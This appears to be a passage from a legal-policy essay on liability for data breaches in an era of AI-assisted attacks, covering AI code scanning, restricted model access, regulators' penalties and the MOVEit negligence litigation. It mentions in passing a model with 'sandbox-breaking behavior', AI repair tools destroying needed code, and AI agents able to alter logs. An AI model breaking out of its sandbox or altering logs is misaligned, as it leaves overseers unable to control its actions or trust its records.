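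By late 2026, the argument for requiring a scan is strong for a company that writes its own internet-facing software, stores sensitive data behind it and employs programmers. Some such companies already scan. Mushahwar and Overton report that most of the findings in Palo Alto Networks' security advisories for May 2026 came from AI models that had searched the code of more than 130 of its products. Palo Alto Networks and Cisco are large sellers of security products, so their practice is weaker evidence of what a retailer with two programmers should do.

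A plaintiff would still have to prove that a scan would have found the flaw. An expert could test this by scanning the old code, but should use a model that the defendant could have obtained at the time and must not give it hints about where the flaw is. A newer model may be more capable, and its training data may even include descriptions of the flaw.

### Who could get the strongest models

Anyone could buy a radio in 1928, but Anthropic has decided who may use its strongest models. From April 2026, only the partners in Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on June 9 the company released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking, and gave existing partners the less restricted Mythos 5. Notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show that even these partners could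 not count on access. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and the company then restored it to a set of US organizations with the government's approval.

Ordinary companies got their first real access to Mythos 5 on August 21, when Anthropic let its scanning product, Claude Security, run on the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers on its Enterprise plan can scan code they own and pay only for the tokens. They receive a list of findings with suggested fixes but can't instruct the model directly. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products on similar terms, so an organization may use the model without applying for access.

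Direct access widened in October, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up three tiers for vetted security professionals, all of which include Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work, but only organizations can apply for the tier that allows simulated attacks. Members must let Anthropic retain data, which some organizations may have good reason to refuse. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free regular scans.

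People outside these programs can use the public models, but Anthropic says that the safeguards on those models block most security work. The safeguards are loosening, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests. People can use an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and Ropes & Gray cite reports that a Chinese one released in June matched Mythos at finding flaws. A plaintiff could argue that this made the capability available to everybody, but the argument is stronger against a bank than against a clinic, because a defender would need the hardware and skill to run such a model.

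Hand wrote of "new and *available* devices", so a court should not blame a defender for lacking a tool that its developer would not sell to it. A company breached in May 2026 that was not a Glasswing partner should therefore not be blamed for lacking Mythos. After August 21, a company that already had an Enterprise plan and wrote its own software would need a reason for not scanning that software. A company that had to apply for access should be able to show that it applied, or explain why it didn't. Defenders that had early access and made little use of it are the most exposed to blame.

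### The danger of a list of known flaws

A company that scans its code may find more flaws than it can fix. If attackers use one of them, the company's list of flaws proves that it knew, so its lawyers may prefer that it never scan. A court can remove much of that incentive by also treating the failure to run a cheap scan as evidence of carelessness, and by accepting a sensible order of repair. Of the 30 real flaws in the example, a company might take up to three days to fix the two that outsiders can reach, and schedule repairs for the other 28. If thieves then use one of the 28, the list can help the defense by showing why the company scheduled that repair for later.

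Wiley Rein suggests that having a lawyer direct the scan may strengthen a claim of privilege, the rule that keeps certain legal communications out of evidence. Privilege generally protects legal advice and preparation for litigation, but not the fact that a server had a flaw. If a company shares its findings only with lawyers, the people who have to fix the flaws may not see them. The list of flaws would also be useful to attackers, so it shouldn't be stored on the network it describes.

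### When an automated repair causes the harm

AI can also write and install the fixes, which would relieve the staff shortage but adds a new way to cause damage. New York's regulator warned companies that use AI for repairs to guard against accidentally destroying code they need. Security Boulevard describes a hypothetical automatic patch that corrupts databases or disables medical devices, and calls liability in such a case "largely undefined". Negligence law traditionally assumes that a person made the decision, and companies wrote their security contracts for human providers. One faulty patch could also bring down systems at thousands of organizations at once, a serious problem for insurers.

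Some of this is not new. If an AI-written patch shuts down the clinic's appointment system, a patient who is harmed will sue the clinic, and the court can examine the human decision to let a tool change that system, with or without testing. Whether the clinic can recover from the tool's seller depends largely on their contract. If the outage costs $30,000 and the contract caps the seller's liability at one year's fees of $12,000, the clinic bears at least $18,000. The clinic should find out how much it could recover before turning on automatic repair.

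Claude Security avoids the hardest version of the problem by requiring a person to review and approve every patch. The approval then becomes the decision that a court examines, and the AI developer will probably point to it. The approval is meaningful only if the reviewer had time to think, and someone who approves 200 patches in an hour spends 18 seconds on each. Ropes & Gray expects organizations to move toward AI that handles most routine repairs by itself, under rules that people set and with a way to stop it. The AI's freedom should depend on whether the organization can undo a mistake. Restoring a web server from last night's backup takes minutes, but nobody can undo an hour of wrong doses from an infusion pump.

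### What a careful defender should write down

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, advises companies to document when they learned of a flaw, what they knew, what they did and why. You and Wuesthoff, in *When Exposure Windows Collapse*, add the name of the person who owned the decision. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie (2026) would also have companies record how they use AI to write code. For flaws without a patch, a useful record would contain:

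- the results of tests on the seven defenses, with dates and any exceptions;
- each scan's date, its tool and version, and the systems it left out;
- for each finding, who checked it, how urgent it was, who decided what to do, and what protection was in place until the repair;
- for each automated repair, the tests it passed, who approved it, and how to reverse it;
- any application for a restricted model, and the answer.

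You and Wuesthoff warn that AI agents often have permission to alter logs, which makes the logs poor evidence. The organization should store the record where its agents can't change it and write each entry as events happen, because an explanation written after a breach will convince few people.

For the clinic, the record could be a page a month. Suppose the entry for January 12 notes that the log-in server accepts connections from anywhere on the internet, that the IT employee priced a gateway at $4,000, and that the director postponed it until summer to pay for a new ultrasound machine. If the group breaks in through a zero-day in February, the entry will hurt the clinic's case, but it will also let the court judge the clinic's actual decision, knowing the gateway's price and the reason for the delay.

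## Applying regulators' rules before and after a breach

A regulator can ask for the clinic's monthly record of security decisions without waiting for a patient to sue. Data protection authorities, consumer protection agencies and financial supervisors mostly apply open-ended standards written before AI made attacks cheap. They can adapt those standards by penalizing an organization after a breach or by announcing beforehand what they now expect.

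### Europe's test and the burden of proof

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security measures "appropriate to the risk". Britain kept this wording after leaving the EU. An organization must consider the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the nature and purposes of its data processing, and how likely and severe the harm to people would be.

This test resembles negligence law's comparison of a precaution's cost with the expected loss, so cheap AI can change the result without any amendment to the rules. AI tools for defenders also advance the state of the art, which is only one factor, so a new AI scanner doesn't become compulsory as soon as it goes on sale.

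The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), which a case note, *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), describes as the first judgment specifically about the GDPR's security rules. In July 2019, news media revealed that hackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's tax agency and that data on more than 6 million people was on the internet. One of those people asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, for the fear that criminals might misuse the data. A Sofia court dismissed the claim, partly because the claimant had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. On appeal, Bulgaria's supreme administrative court sent a series of questions to the EU court, which gave these answers:

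- A successful hack doesn't prove by itself that the security was inadequate, because the GDPR requires organizations to manage risk, not eliminate it.
- The organization must prove that its security was appropriate. The claimant doesn't have to prove the opposite.
- The judge must first identify the risks and then examine the measures themselves, including how the organization applied them and what effect they had in practice.
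- An expert's report is not always necessary, and it is never automatically enough.
- An organization can't escape liability just because criminals did the damage, but it can if it proves that its own failure didn't cause the loss.

The Court also held that fear of misuse can itself count as damage, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023). British courts may consider the judgment but don't have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

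The burden of proof can decide a case when evidence is missing. Suppose the clinic has lost its logs and never tested its server, so nobody can tell whether the server was set up properly. The patient would lose on that point in an ordinary American negligence suit, but the clinic would lose on it under the GDPR.

### The Federal Trade Commission's power

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Promising strong security and not providing it can be deceptive.

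In the Wyndham case, hackers broke into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no authority over data security and had never told companies what it required. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments in 2015. It held that the company was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute might mean, and that the FTC's guide for businesses and its earlier complaints had helped give that notice. The court added that Wyndham should have recognized the problem after the second attack at the latest. A non-binding guide can therefore weaken a defendant's claim that it didn't know what the law required.

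A second case, LabMD, limited the orders the FTC can issue. An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed a file-sharing program that exposed a file on about 9,300 patients, and the FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a reasonable security program. Another appeals court struck down the order in 2018 because it was too vague to enforce. The judges assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair, so the ruling doesn't lower the standard of care. But the FTC now has to specify in its orders what a company must do, such as patch by a deadline or scan regularly for exposed machines. The wording of an order matters because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order.

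Simon and colleagues write that the FTC increasingly looks at whether security programs keep up with new threats, but they cite no decision that depended on AI.

### Three penalties for older attacks

Three recent penalties show what regulators punish in practice. The attacks that led to them took place between 2020 and 2023, before criminals were using teams of AI agents.

| Organization | Main failures | How long they lasted | Penalty | From discovery to penalty |
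|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Staffordshire, a British water group | Little monitoring, no vulnerability scans, unpatched and obsolete servers | Nearly 23 months | £963,900 (May 2026) | 3 years 10 months |
| Capita, a British outsourcing company | Repeated warnings ignored, slow response to an alert | 58 hours for the alert, far longer for the rest | £14 million (October 2025) | 2 years 7 months |
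| Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company | Weak log-in checks, an unsupported server, an untrained response team | Nearly 7 months | A$5.8 million (October 2025) | 3 years 7 months |

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued the first two penalties. Its *Penalty Notice to South Staffordshire Plc & South Staffordshire Water Plc* (2026) describes an intruder who got in through a phishing email in September 2020, apparently did nothing for 20 months, and then began moving through the network in May 2022. South Staffordshire noticed in July because its systems were running slowly. Data on 633,887 people appeared on the dark web.

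In December 2021, South Staffordshire's outside security service was monitoring only 5 percent of the group's systems. Some machines ran a 2003 version of Windows that Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2015. Two central servers still lacked a patch for ZeroLogon, a flaw public since August 2020. The intruder got in another way but used ZeroLogon later. When the ICO asked for vulnerability scans from the 20 months before May 2022, South Staffordshire had none. The ICO didn't have to show that each failure caused the theft, because inadequate security is itself a violation of the GDPR.

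Each of these failures was basic, and would have been careless even if no attacker had used AI. An ICO official, quoted in teiss' *ICO fines South Staffordshire £963,900 over significant data protection failures*, called the missing controls "established, widely understood and effective".

The size of the fine is a poor guide to how much security the law requires, because the ICO did not base any step of the calculation on what better security would have cost or how much harm it would have prevented. The ICO started with the legal maximum of £17.5 million, took 15 percent of it because it rated the violation medium in seriousness, and then took 85 percent of that to reflect the group's size, which came to £2,231,250. It then deducted 20 percent for cooperation and help to customers, 10 percent to keep the fine proportionate, and 40 percent for an early settlement.

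The fine came to about £1.52 for each person whose data the intruder published. At that rate, a breach of the clinic's 30,000 records would bring a fine of about £46,000. With a 10 percent yearly chance of a breach, the expected fine would be £4,600 a year, far too little to make the clinic pay for faster patching. The ICO doesn't set fines per record, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that lawsuits and lost business are bigger threats to a small defender than fines.

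Speed mattered more in Capita's case. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file on March 22, 2023, and a high-priority alert followed within ten minutes. Capita took 58 hours to isolate the computer. Figueiredo (2025) reports in *Capita's privacy fine appropriate for 'egregious' failings, UK watchdog says* that the company should have acted within 60 minutes and had ignored repeated warnings about its weaknesses. ITPro's *Capita fined £14 million after it 'failed to ensure the security'* adds that Capita failed to stop intruders from gaining wider access and moving through its network.

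The ICO first proposed fining Capita £45 million and settled for £14 million, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO fines Capita £14 million over 2023 data breach* (2025). A subsidiary that handled data for other organizations had to pay £6 million of this, according to Moir's *ICO fines Capita £14 million for data breaches*. A supplier can therefore be liable to the regulator as well as to its customers.

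Capita's 58-hour delay in isolating the machine was already a serious failure in 2023, but AI could make a shorter delay a failure too. If an intruder needed two days to find the valuable files, isolating the machine after five hours would probably have protected them. The FBI has reported that an automated attack can get into a network in under three hours, so five hours may now be too slow. Capita's case does not settle whether a five-hour delay would now be careless.

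The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)* (2025) was the first decision to interpret the country's duty to take reasonable steps to protect personal information. Whether steps are reasonable depends on circumstances such as how sensitive the data is, the harm its disclosure could cause, the organization's size, earlier attacks, and the "cybersecurity environment" in which the organization operates. A court could take attacks that AI has made cheap into account as part of that environment. The organization's steps must be reasonable as a whole, but they don't have to be the best possible or include every reasonable measure.

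Australian Clinical Labs bought the assets of a smaller company, Medlab, on December 19, 2021, and planned to absorb its computer systems by the end of June 2022. Criminals attacked those systems in February 2022, 68 days after the purchase, and took data on more than 223,000 people. Medlab's security also had basic failures. Staff could reach its network remotely without a second proof of identity, its firewalls kept only an hour of logs, and a server ran software that Microsoft had stopped supporting in January 2020. The court counted the violation from the day of the purchase, so the buyer got no grace period to absorb the systems.

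The company also relied too much on a consultant, who monitored only three of at least 127 affected computers and advised that the attack had harmed nobody. The company knew how limited the investigation was but accepted the conclusion. After learning in June that the stolen data was online, it took 24 days to notify the regulator, although it admitted that two or three would have been enough. Of the A$5.8 million, A$1.6 million was for the poor assessment and the late notice. The clinic, with one IT employee, would also need outside help to investigate a breach, but it would remain responsible for checking whether the investigation covered enough to support the conclusion.

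All three organizations admitted their failures. The Australian judge still had to be satisfied that the agreed penalty was appropriate, but none of the organizations had argued that its security was adequate. The cases therefore offer little guidance on how to judge an organization that had basic security in place and was merely slower than an AI-assisted attacker.

### What regulators have written about AI

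Regulators moved faster in their letters and guidance than in binding rules. Ignoring these documents doesn't by itself break the law, but they show how a regulator intends to apply it. They also make it harder for a defender to claim later that the threat was unforeseeable.

The ICO's *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (May 14, 2026) covers every organization that holds personal data in Britain. The ICO advises them to understand the threats, get the basics right and add layers of defense, restrict access, improve detection and response, and protect personal data, partly by holding less of it. It warns that basic security "alone is not enough" against AI, but also writes that "none of this is new". These statements are compatible because layered defenses were good practice before AI. Regulators may now treat their absence as more serious.

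The ICO doesn't set its own deadline for installing patches, but it expects organizations to have the controls in Cyber Essentials, which include the 14-day limit for serious updates. It may therefore use that limit as evidence of what was appropriate, even for a small firm that never applied for a certificate.

The next day, Britain's FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, said in a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury that firms should be able to fix vulnerabilities "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", with automation where appropriate. They added in a footnote that the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations". Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) nonetheless treats the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing rules. Firms are safer acting on that reading,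 although a firm in a dispute could fairly quote the footnote.

New York's financial regulator took a different approach in its two letters of May 21. Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues (2026), in *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks*, explain that one letter describes a "heightened threat environment", in which firms should consider stronger measures, and names the release of powerful AI models as a possible trigger. The letters leave each firm to decide which measures suit its circumstances. Firms can prepare stricter procedures and switch to them when the danger rises. If the danger never falls again, these emergency measures may become the ordinary standard.

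Australia's regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds was more critical. APRA (2026) examined a group of large institutions and found that their timelines for patching and similar repairs were "not consistently aligned to the accelerated threat environment". In its April letter, it threatened enforcement against firms that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. APRA treats this as applying its existing standards, but Clayton Utz argues in *APRA's AI letter* that the letter goes well beyond them. If the law firm is right, a company could meet the written standard and still face criticism from APRA, though it would have a good argument against a penalty based on the letter alone.

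None of this creates a general duty to use AI for defense. The British authorities want firms to "consider" AI-enabled defenses. Ashurst (2026) reports that ASIC, Australia's markets regulator, told firms not to wait for advanced AI tools before improving their security. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), written after nine meetings with more than 380 organizations, records participants' view that defensive AI was promising but still limited, and no substitute for basic security. These statements will give only modest help to a plaintiff trying to prove that a company was careless not to scan its code with AI.

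The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, went furthest. Its *Letter on AI enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), dated July 7, calls for "immediate and proactive measures". Banks had until October 31 to submit action plans, according to *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), a summary by the Austrian regulator FMA. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) calls this a "material escalation". If a bank's plan promises to patch exposed servers within five days, its supervisor can check whether it did, even though no statute sets that deadline.

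AFME, a trade body for banks in Europe, wants ECB supervisors to tolerate more service downtime so that banks can install patches. The request is reasonable because supervisors also press banks to keep their services running. If a regulator demands faster patching but punishes every brief outage, careful firms will be faulted either for patching too slowly or for the downtime that patching requires.

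### Managers' duties and reporting deadlines

Three other measures cover who must oversee security and how soon an organization must report an attack. NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of important services such as energy, transport and health. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU regulation for the financial sector. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing rules for essential services to other organizations, such as data centers and companies that manage other firms' IT.

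| | Duty on management | Reports of a serious incident | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Approve and oversee security measures, take training, and face possible personal liability | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month later | National laws were due by October 2024, and many countries were late |
| DORA | Bear final responsibility for managing technology risk | First notice within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of discovering it; later reports follow | In application since January 2025 |
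| British bill, as introduced | No personal liability like that in NIS2 | First notice within 24 hours, full report within 72 hours | Through the House of Commons in June 2026 and on to the Lords |

Simon and colleagues write that NIS2 makes managers personally liable for failures. The directive leaves the details to national law, so a manager's liability depends on the country. It still changes how a board should treat a decision like the clinic director's choice to buy an ultrasound machine before a gateway. A board that has to approve the security measures can't easily say that the IT employee never told it about the risk.

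Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reports that the British bill had its third reading on June 16. Anyone applying the bill's duties to a breach would need to check whether they were in force on the day of the breach.

The deadlines can overlap. Suppose a European clinic with sixty employees, large enough to fall under NIS2, discovers a theft of patient records at 6 p.m. on a Friday. NIS2 requires an early warning by 6 p.m. on Saturday and a fuller notice by 6 p.m. on Monday. Because the records are personal data, the GDPR also requires a separate notice by 6 p.m. on Monday. Slaughter and May (2026) point out that NIS2 has no single authority for organizations that operate in several countries, so they may have to notify the authority in each country. The EU is preparing common forms and a single reporting platform, which would reduce the paperwork but not the time pressure.

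These deadlines start when an organization learns of the incident, so faster attacks don't shorten them. But they can still reward poor monitoring, because an organization doesn't have to report a breach it hasn't noticed. The duty to detect intruders has to prevent this. After the South Staffordshire case, the ICO said that "waiting for performance issues or a ransom note" is not acceptable, as quoted in Water Industry Journal's *South Staffordshire fined nearly £1m after major cyber-attack and data breach*.

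The first year of DORA reports gives some support to defenders who resist stricter rules. Osborne Clarke report that European supervisors found relatively few cybersecurity incidents among the major technology failures of 2025, and took this as a sign that existing safeguards were working. Nearly a third of major incidents began with a failure at an outside company. But the figures cover only finance and end before the attacks of autumn 2026.

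### How guidance turns into a penalty

Regulators have so far changed the standard in their letters but not in these three penalties, partly because penalties take years. These three came 31 to 46 months after the organizations discovered the attacks. At that pace, a penalty for an attack discovered in October 2026 would come between spring 2029 and summer 2030. The lack of a penalty for defending too slowly against AI-assisted attacks is therefore weak evidence that regulators will tolerate slowness.

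In the South Staffordshire notice, the ICO described a recommended practice for each failure, usually from the NCSC, and explained how the group had fallen short of it. Slaughter and May conclude that NCSC guidance now frequently informs the legal standard of care. If that continues, the NCSC's 2026 advice on AI attacks could appear in penalty notices at the end of the decade.

A defender should check the dates of any guidance that a regulator cites. According to its notes, the ICO looked up the NCSC's pages in December 2025, although South Staffordshire's failures ended in August 2022. The gap probably made no difference in that case, since the group admitted its failures and the dangers of old software and missing patches were well known. In a contested case about AI, a few months could matter a great deal, so the regulator should produce the version of the guidance that was available when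 the defender made its decision.

If the clinic had been in Britain, its March breach would have been easy to judge under the old standard. The criminals attacked about three weeks after the maker published the patch, well past the 14-day limit for installing it. It would be much harder to judge a clinic that had scheduled the patch for the tenth day and lost its records on the ninth.

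## Deciding a negligence claim over a breach

Before an American jury decides whether waiting until the tenth day was careless, the patient must persuade a judge that a federal court can hear the claim, that the clinic owed a duty of care, and that the criminals' part in the theft doesn't excuse the clinic. Many suits end at one of these stages or settle soon afterwards.

The MOVEit litigation arose from thefts through MOVEit Transfer, a Progress Software program that organizations use to send each other large files. In the last days of May 2023, a criminal group called Cl0p used a zero-day, a flaw not yet known to Progress, to copy files from one organization's server after another. Progress published a patch on May 31. The security company Emsisoft counted more than 2,700 affected organizations and over 90 million affected people. The thieves didn't have the AI agents of 2026, but the case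 is still a good guide to what can happen when zero-days are easy to find, because the same unknown flaw exposed thousands of organizations at once.

A federal panel sent the lawsuits to one judge in Boston, Allison Burroughs, who handles everything before trial. Some defendants were more directly involved with the flawed software than others. Suppose the clinic hires a billing company, which hires a mailing house that runs MOVEit to receive patient files. A patient might sue Progress, the mailing house, the billing company, and the clinic. Burroughs is testing the arguments on a few representative defendants, called bellwethers.

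### An injury that a federal court can hear

Federal courts decide only real disputes, so a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made standing harder to prove for people who have lost control of their data but have not yet lost anything else. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court let those 1,853 seek damages but not the other 6,332, because a false label that stays in a company's files is not a concrete injury. A risk of future harm may support a request for an injunction, but not, by itself, a claim for damages.

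Suppose criminals have used the records of 300 of the clinic's 30,000 patients for fraud. Those 300 have standing, but the other 29,700 must show more than worry about the future. Appeals courts differ on what is enough. The appeals court whose rulings bind the Boston court was fairly generous in *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023), where hackers had taken the records of more than 75,000 patients. Somebody had filed a false tax return in one plaintiff's name. Another plaintiff had seen no misuse but had spent hours checking accounts. The court let both sue. It reasoned that the danger to the second plaintiff was real because the thieves had taken the data deliberately and somebody had already misused some of it, and that the lost hours were an injury already suffered.

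More than 100 defendants in the MOVEit case argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, but Judge Burroughs let the case continue in December 2024. AI should make it easier for plaintiffs to win such rulings. A clinic could once argue that no criminal would get around to reading one patient's file among 30,000, but an AI model can read all of them.

Even if patients establish standing early in a case, a clinic can challenge it again when the patients ask to proceed as a class and again at trial, because *TransUnion* also requires every class member to have standing before collecting damages. Patients who fail in federal court can often try a state court, where the federal standing requirement doesn't apply.

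### Whether the organization owed a duty

Duty is a question of state law, and the states disagree. The best-known case in favor of a duty is *Dittman v. UPMC*, which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court decided in 2018. Thieves took Social Security numbers, bank details and other data on about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group, and used some of it to file false tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC kept the data on an internet-connected system without adequate encryption, firewalls or log-in checks. Two lower courts refused to recognize a duty, partly because they thought that decision belonged to the legislature. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an employer that requires its staff to hand over data, and then stores it in a way that lets thieves in, has helped create the danger and must take reasonable care against it.

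UPMC later settled for $2.65 million, so no jury decided whether its firewalls were adequate.

By contrast, Georgia's Supreme Court found no general duty in state law to protect people's Social Security numbers in *McConnell v. Department of Labor* (2019). A state employee had mistakenly emailed a spreadsheet containing thousands of them to about 1,000 recipients. But in 2023 a federal appeals court, applying Georgia law, let a former employee sue Paradies, a company that runs airport shops, over a ransomware attack. It reasoned that a large employer holding such data could have foreseen the attack. The outcomes may differ because of the relationship between the parties and whether a criminal was the obvious danger.

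The clinic has a weak argument on this point in most states, because it chose to collect the records and its patients had to provide them. Progress had a better argument, since most of the people whose files passed through its program had never dealt with the company, but the negligence claim against it survived.

### The July 2025 ruling

On July 31, 2025, Burroughs ruled on requests from 15 bellwether defendants to dismiss the case. According to Hagens Berman's *Court Responds to Defendants’ Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025), a summary by a law firm on the plaintiffs' side, the negligence claims survived against every group of defendants. So did claims under Massachusetts consumer law, claims under the part of California's competition law that bans unfair practices, and claims by people who said the companies' contracts were made partly for their benefit. Burroughs granted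 the requests in part, so she dismissed some other claims against at least some of the defendants. Law360's *In re: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, a running list of events in the case, describes the result as a slimmer case against Progress and four groups of companies that used its program.

The defendants had the obvious argument that hardly anybody except the thieves knew of the flaw. *MDL Order No. 34* (Levenson, 2026) quotes Burroughs's answer that defendants who didn't know about this particular vulnerability could still be a legal cause of the harm if they failed to take "proper precautionary measures" or to adequately vet their vendors. Burroughs was asking what the companies should have done about unknown flaws in general.

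The criminals' role doesn't break the chain of causation either. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law for judges, says that if the risk of a crime is what makes conduct careless, the crime can't excuse it. Organizations secure servers full of medical records because somebody may try to steal the records, so a theft doesn't excuse careless security.

The ruling does not mean that Progress or its customers were negligent. When deciding a request to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and considers only whether they would make a valid case. If a patient alleges that a clinic had no alarm on its database, the judge must assume that is true, even if the clinic has invoices for one. In the Progress case, Burroughs expressly read the complaint "broadly". A lawyer can cite the ruling to show that an unknown flaw is not a complete defense,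 but it does not support an expert's claim that running MOVEit in May 2023 was careless.

### Linking the carelessness to the theft

The court has not yet decided what reasonable care required of the MOVEit defendants, but a dispute over evidence has shown what plaintiffs will have to prove. Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson ruled on the dispute on May 8, 2026. The plaintiffs wanted information from companies that had never used MOVEit themselves but were customers of two vendors, PBI and Welltok, whose servers the thieves had reached.

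The plaintiffs had alleged that PBI's customers should have vetted it properly and carried out routine audits. They had accused Welltok's customers of poor oversight and of failing to follow Federal Trade Commission guidelines. Now they asked for diagrams of the customers' own networks, their rules for keeping data, the security tools and standards they used, and their histories of earlier breaches. They argued that a company that was careless with its own security had probably also been careless in checking its vendors.

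Levenson refused all four requests. The plaintiffs could already ask how the companies had vetted their vendors, including about later audits and monitoring, and that was the best evidence on the question. The case was about failures that could plausibly have contributed to the MOVEit thefts, not "negligence in the air", a phrase from the 1928 decision *Palsgraf*. The customers' earlier breaches mattered little because the standard of care was the same whether or not a company had suffered one.

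That last point has limits, because it came in a ruling on what evidence one side must hand over and concerned companies a step away from the hacked servers. If intruders had already broken into a clinic's own log-in server once, the clinic would have a hard time keeping that break-in out of a case about a later one.

Vetting claims are difficult to win after a zero-day because the patient must show that better vetting would have made a difference. A patient can easily call the clinic careless for never asking its billing company about security, but no questionnaire would have revealed the flaw if Progress didn't know about it. The patient has to find a question whose answer would have changed something, such as how long files stay on the transfer server. If an honest answer had been "forever", the clinic could have insisted on deletion after a week, and most of its patients' files would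 not have been there to steal.

### What the stolen data was worth

Some losses are easy to count, such as money that a fraudster takes from a patient's account and the bank doesn't refund. But many courts apply the economic loss rule, which limits negligence claims for financial harm that didn't come with an injury or property damage. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court refused to apply it in *Dittman*, because UPMC's duty arose from general law and not from a contract. The federal appeals court in Boston did apply it in 2009, when banks sued the retailer TJX over stolen card data.

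Most patients will have lost time and privacy but no money, so lawyers have tried to put a price on the data. The MOVEit plaintiffs asked what their information had been worth to the companies that held it. Levenson reviewed two earlier cases, against the hotel companies MGM and Marriott, and concluded that no one had yet connected the market value of stolen data to a calculation of loss. He thought it better to find out first whether the companies had any documents about what the data was worth to them, and to leave the legal question for later.

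Suppose a criminal pays $10 for a patient's record, the clinic earns $300 a year from treating that patient, and the patient spends six hours changing passwords and arguing with a bank. The record's price and the clinic's earnings have little to do with what the patient lost. The price would be an especially poor measure if cheaper attacks let thieves flood the market with stolen records. If it dropped to $1, damages based on it would fall by 90%, while each patient's trouble stayed the same.

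More breaches also make fraud harder to trace. In *Resnick v. AvMed* (2012), thieves stole laptops from a health insurer, and two customers suffered identity theft 10 and 14 months later. A federal appeals court let their lawsuit proceed because the laptops held the same kind of information that the fraudsters used, and because both customers said they had guarded it carefully. That reasoning is weaker for a patient whose Social Security number has leaked from a clinic and three other companies in three years, because the clinic can blame any of the others. A blackmail letter that quotes a diagnosis from the clinic's files is much better evidence that the clinic's breach caused the harm than a fraudulent credit card is.

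### "The attack was new"

This defense is weak for the clinic's March breach, because the software maker had announced the flaw and published a patch three weeks earlier. That announcement was enough warning, even if the clinic knew nothing about AI hacking.

In the February version, the criminals use a zero-day, so the clinic can truthfully say that nobody had warned it about the flaw. Burroughs's ruling suggests that this defense won't be enough to end the case. By 2026, any organization could have learned from the MOVEit attack that criminals use unknown flaws to steal personal data from servers in bulk.

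A clinic might once have had a better argument, that such attacks were aimed at other organizations. In 2020, a business with sixty employees could reasonably have believed that a gang with a valuable zero-day would use it against a bank. Public warnings about AI have weakened that argument more than any other. A clinic that read the autumn notices could no longer count on being overlooked.

The warnings also make the speed of an attack foreseeable. Suppose the clinic has an alarm that emails its IT employee, who reads the emails each morning. If intruders break in at 10 p.m. and finish copying by 1 a.m., the employee reads the alert too late to stop them. In 2023, a clinic could have called such a fast theft surprising. After the FBI described intrusions that took less than three hours, the clinic would have to explain why nobody was available at night, perhaps by showing what a night service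 would have cost.

The FBI's notice was public by November 17, 2026. A clinic hacked three days later had time to switch off a forgotten remote log-in but not to buy and install a gateway. A court should allow time to act on a warning, based on how long the precaution takes.

Even a clear warning proves only that the clinic should have expected trouble. When agencies announce that breaches will occur, every breach is foreseeable in a general way, and the remaining question is what the clinic should have done. A clinic may have foreseen an attack and still have taken reasonable care if it prioritized its patches by CISA's table and lost its data because an attacker combined two flaws that the table allowed it to postpone.

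### "No care would have stopped it"

A clinic can concede that it was careless and still win, because the patient has to show that reasonable care would more likely than not have prevented the loss. For example, if a clinic left patches uninstalled for three months but the data was stolen through a flaw that had no patch, the delay didn't cause the theft.

The problem is worse when nobody can tell how the intruder got in. In the earlier example, faster patching would have prevented seven in ten breaches when most attacks came after a patch, but only one in twenty when most came before. In the first case, a patient with no other evidence could at least argue that faster patching would probably have prevented this breach. The clinic's conduct is the same in both cases, but cheap zero-days turn a claim the patient might win into one the patient would almost certainly lose.

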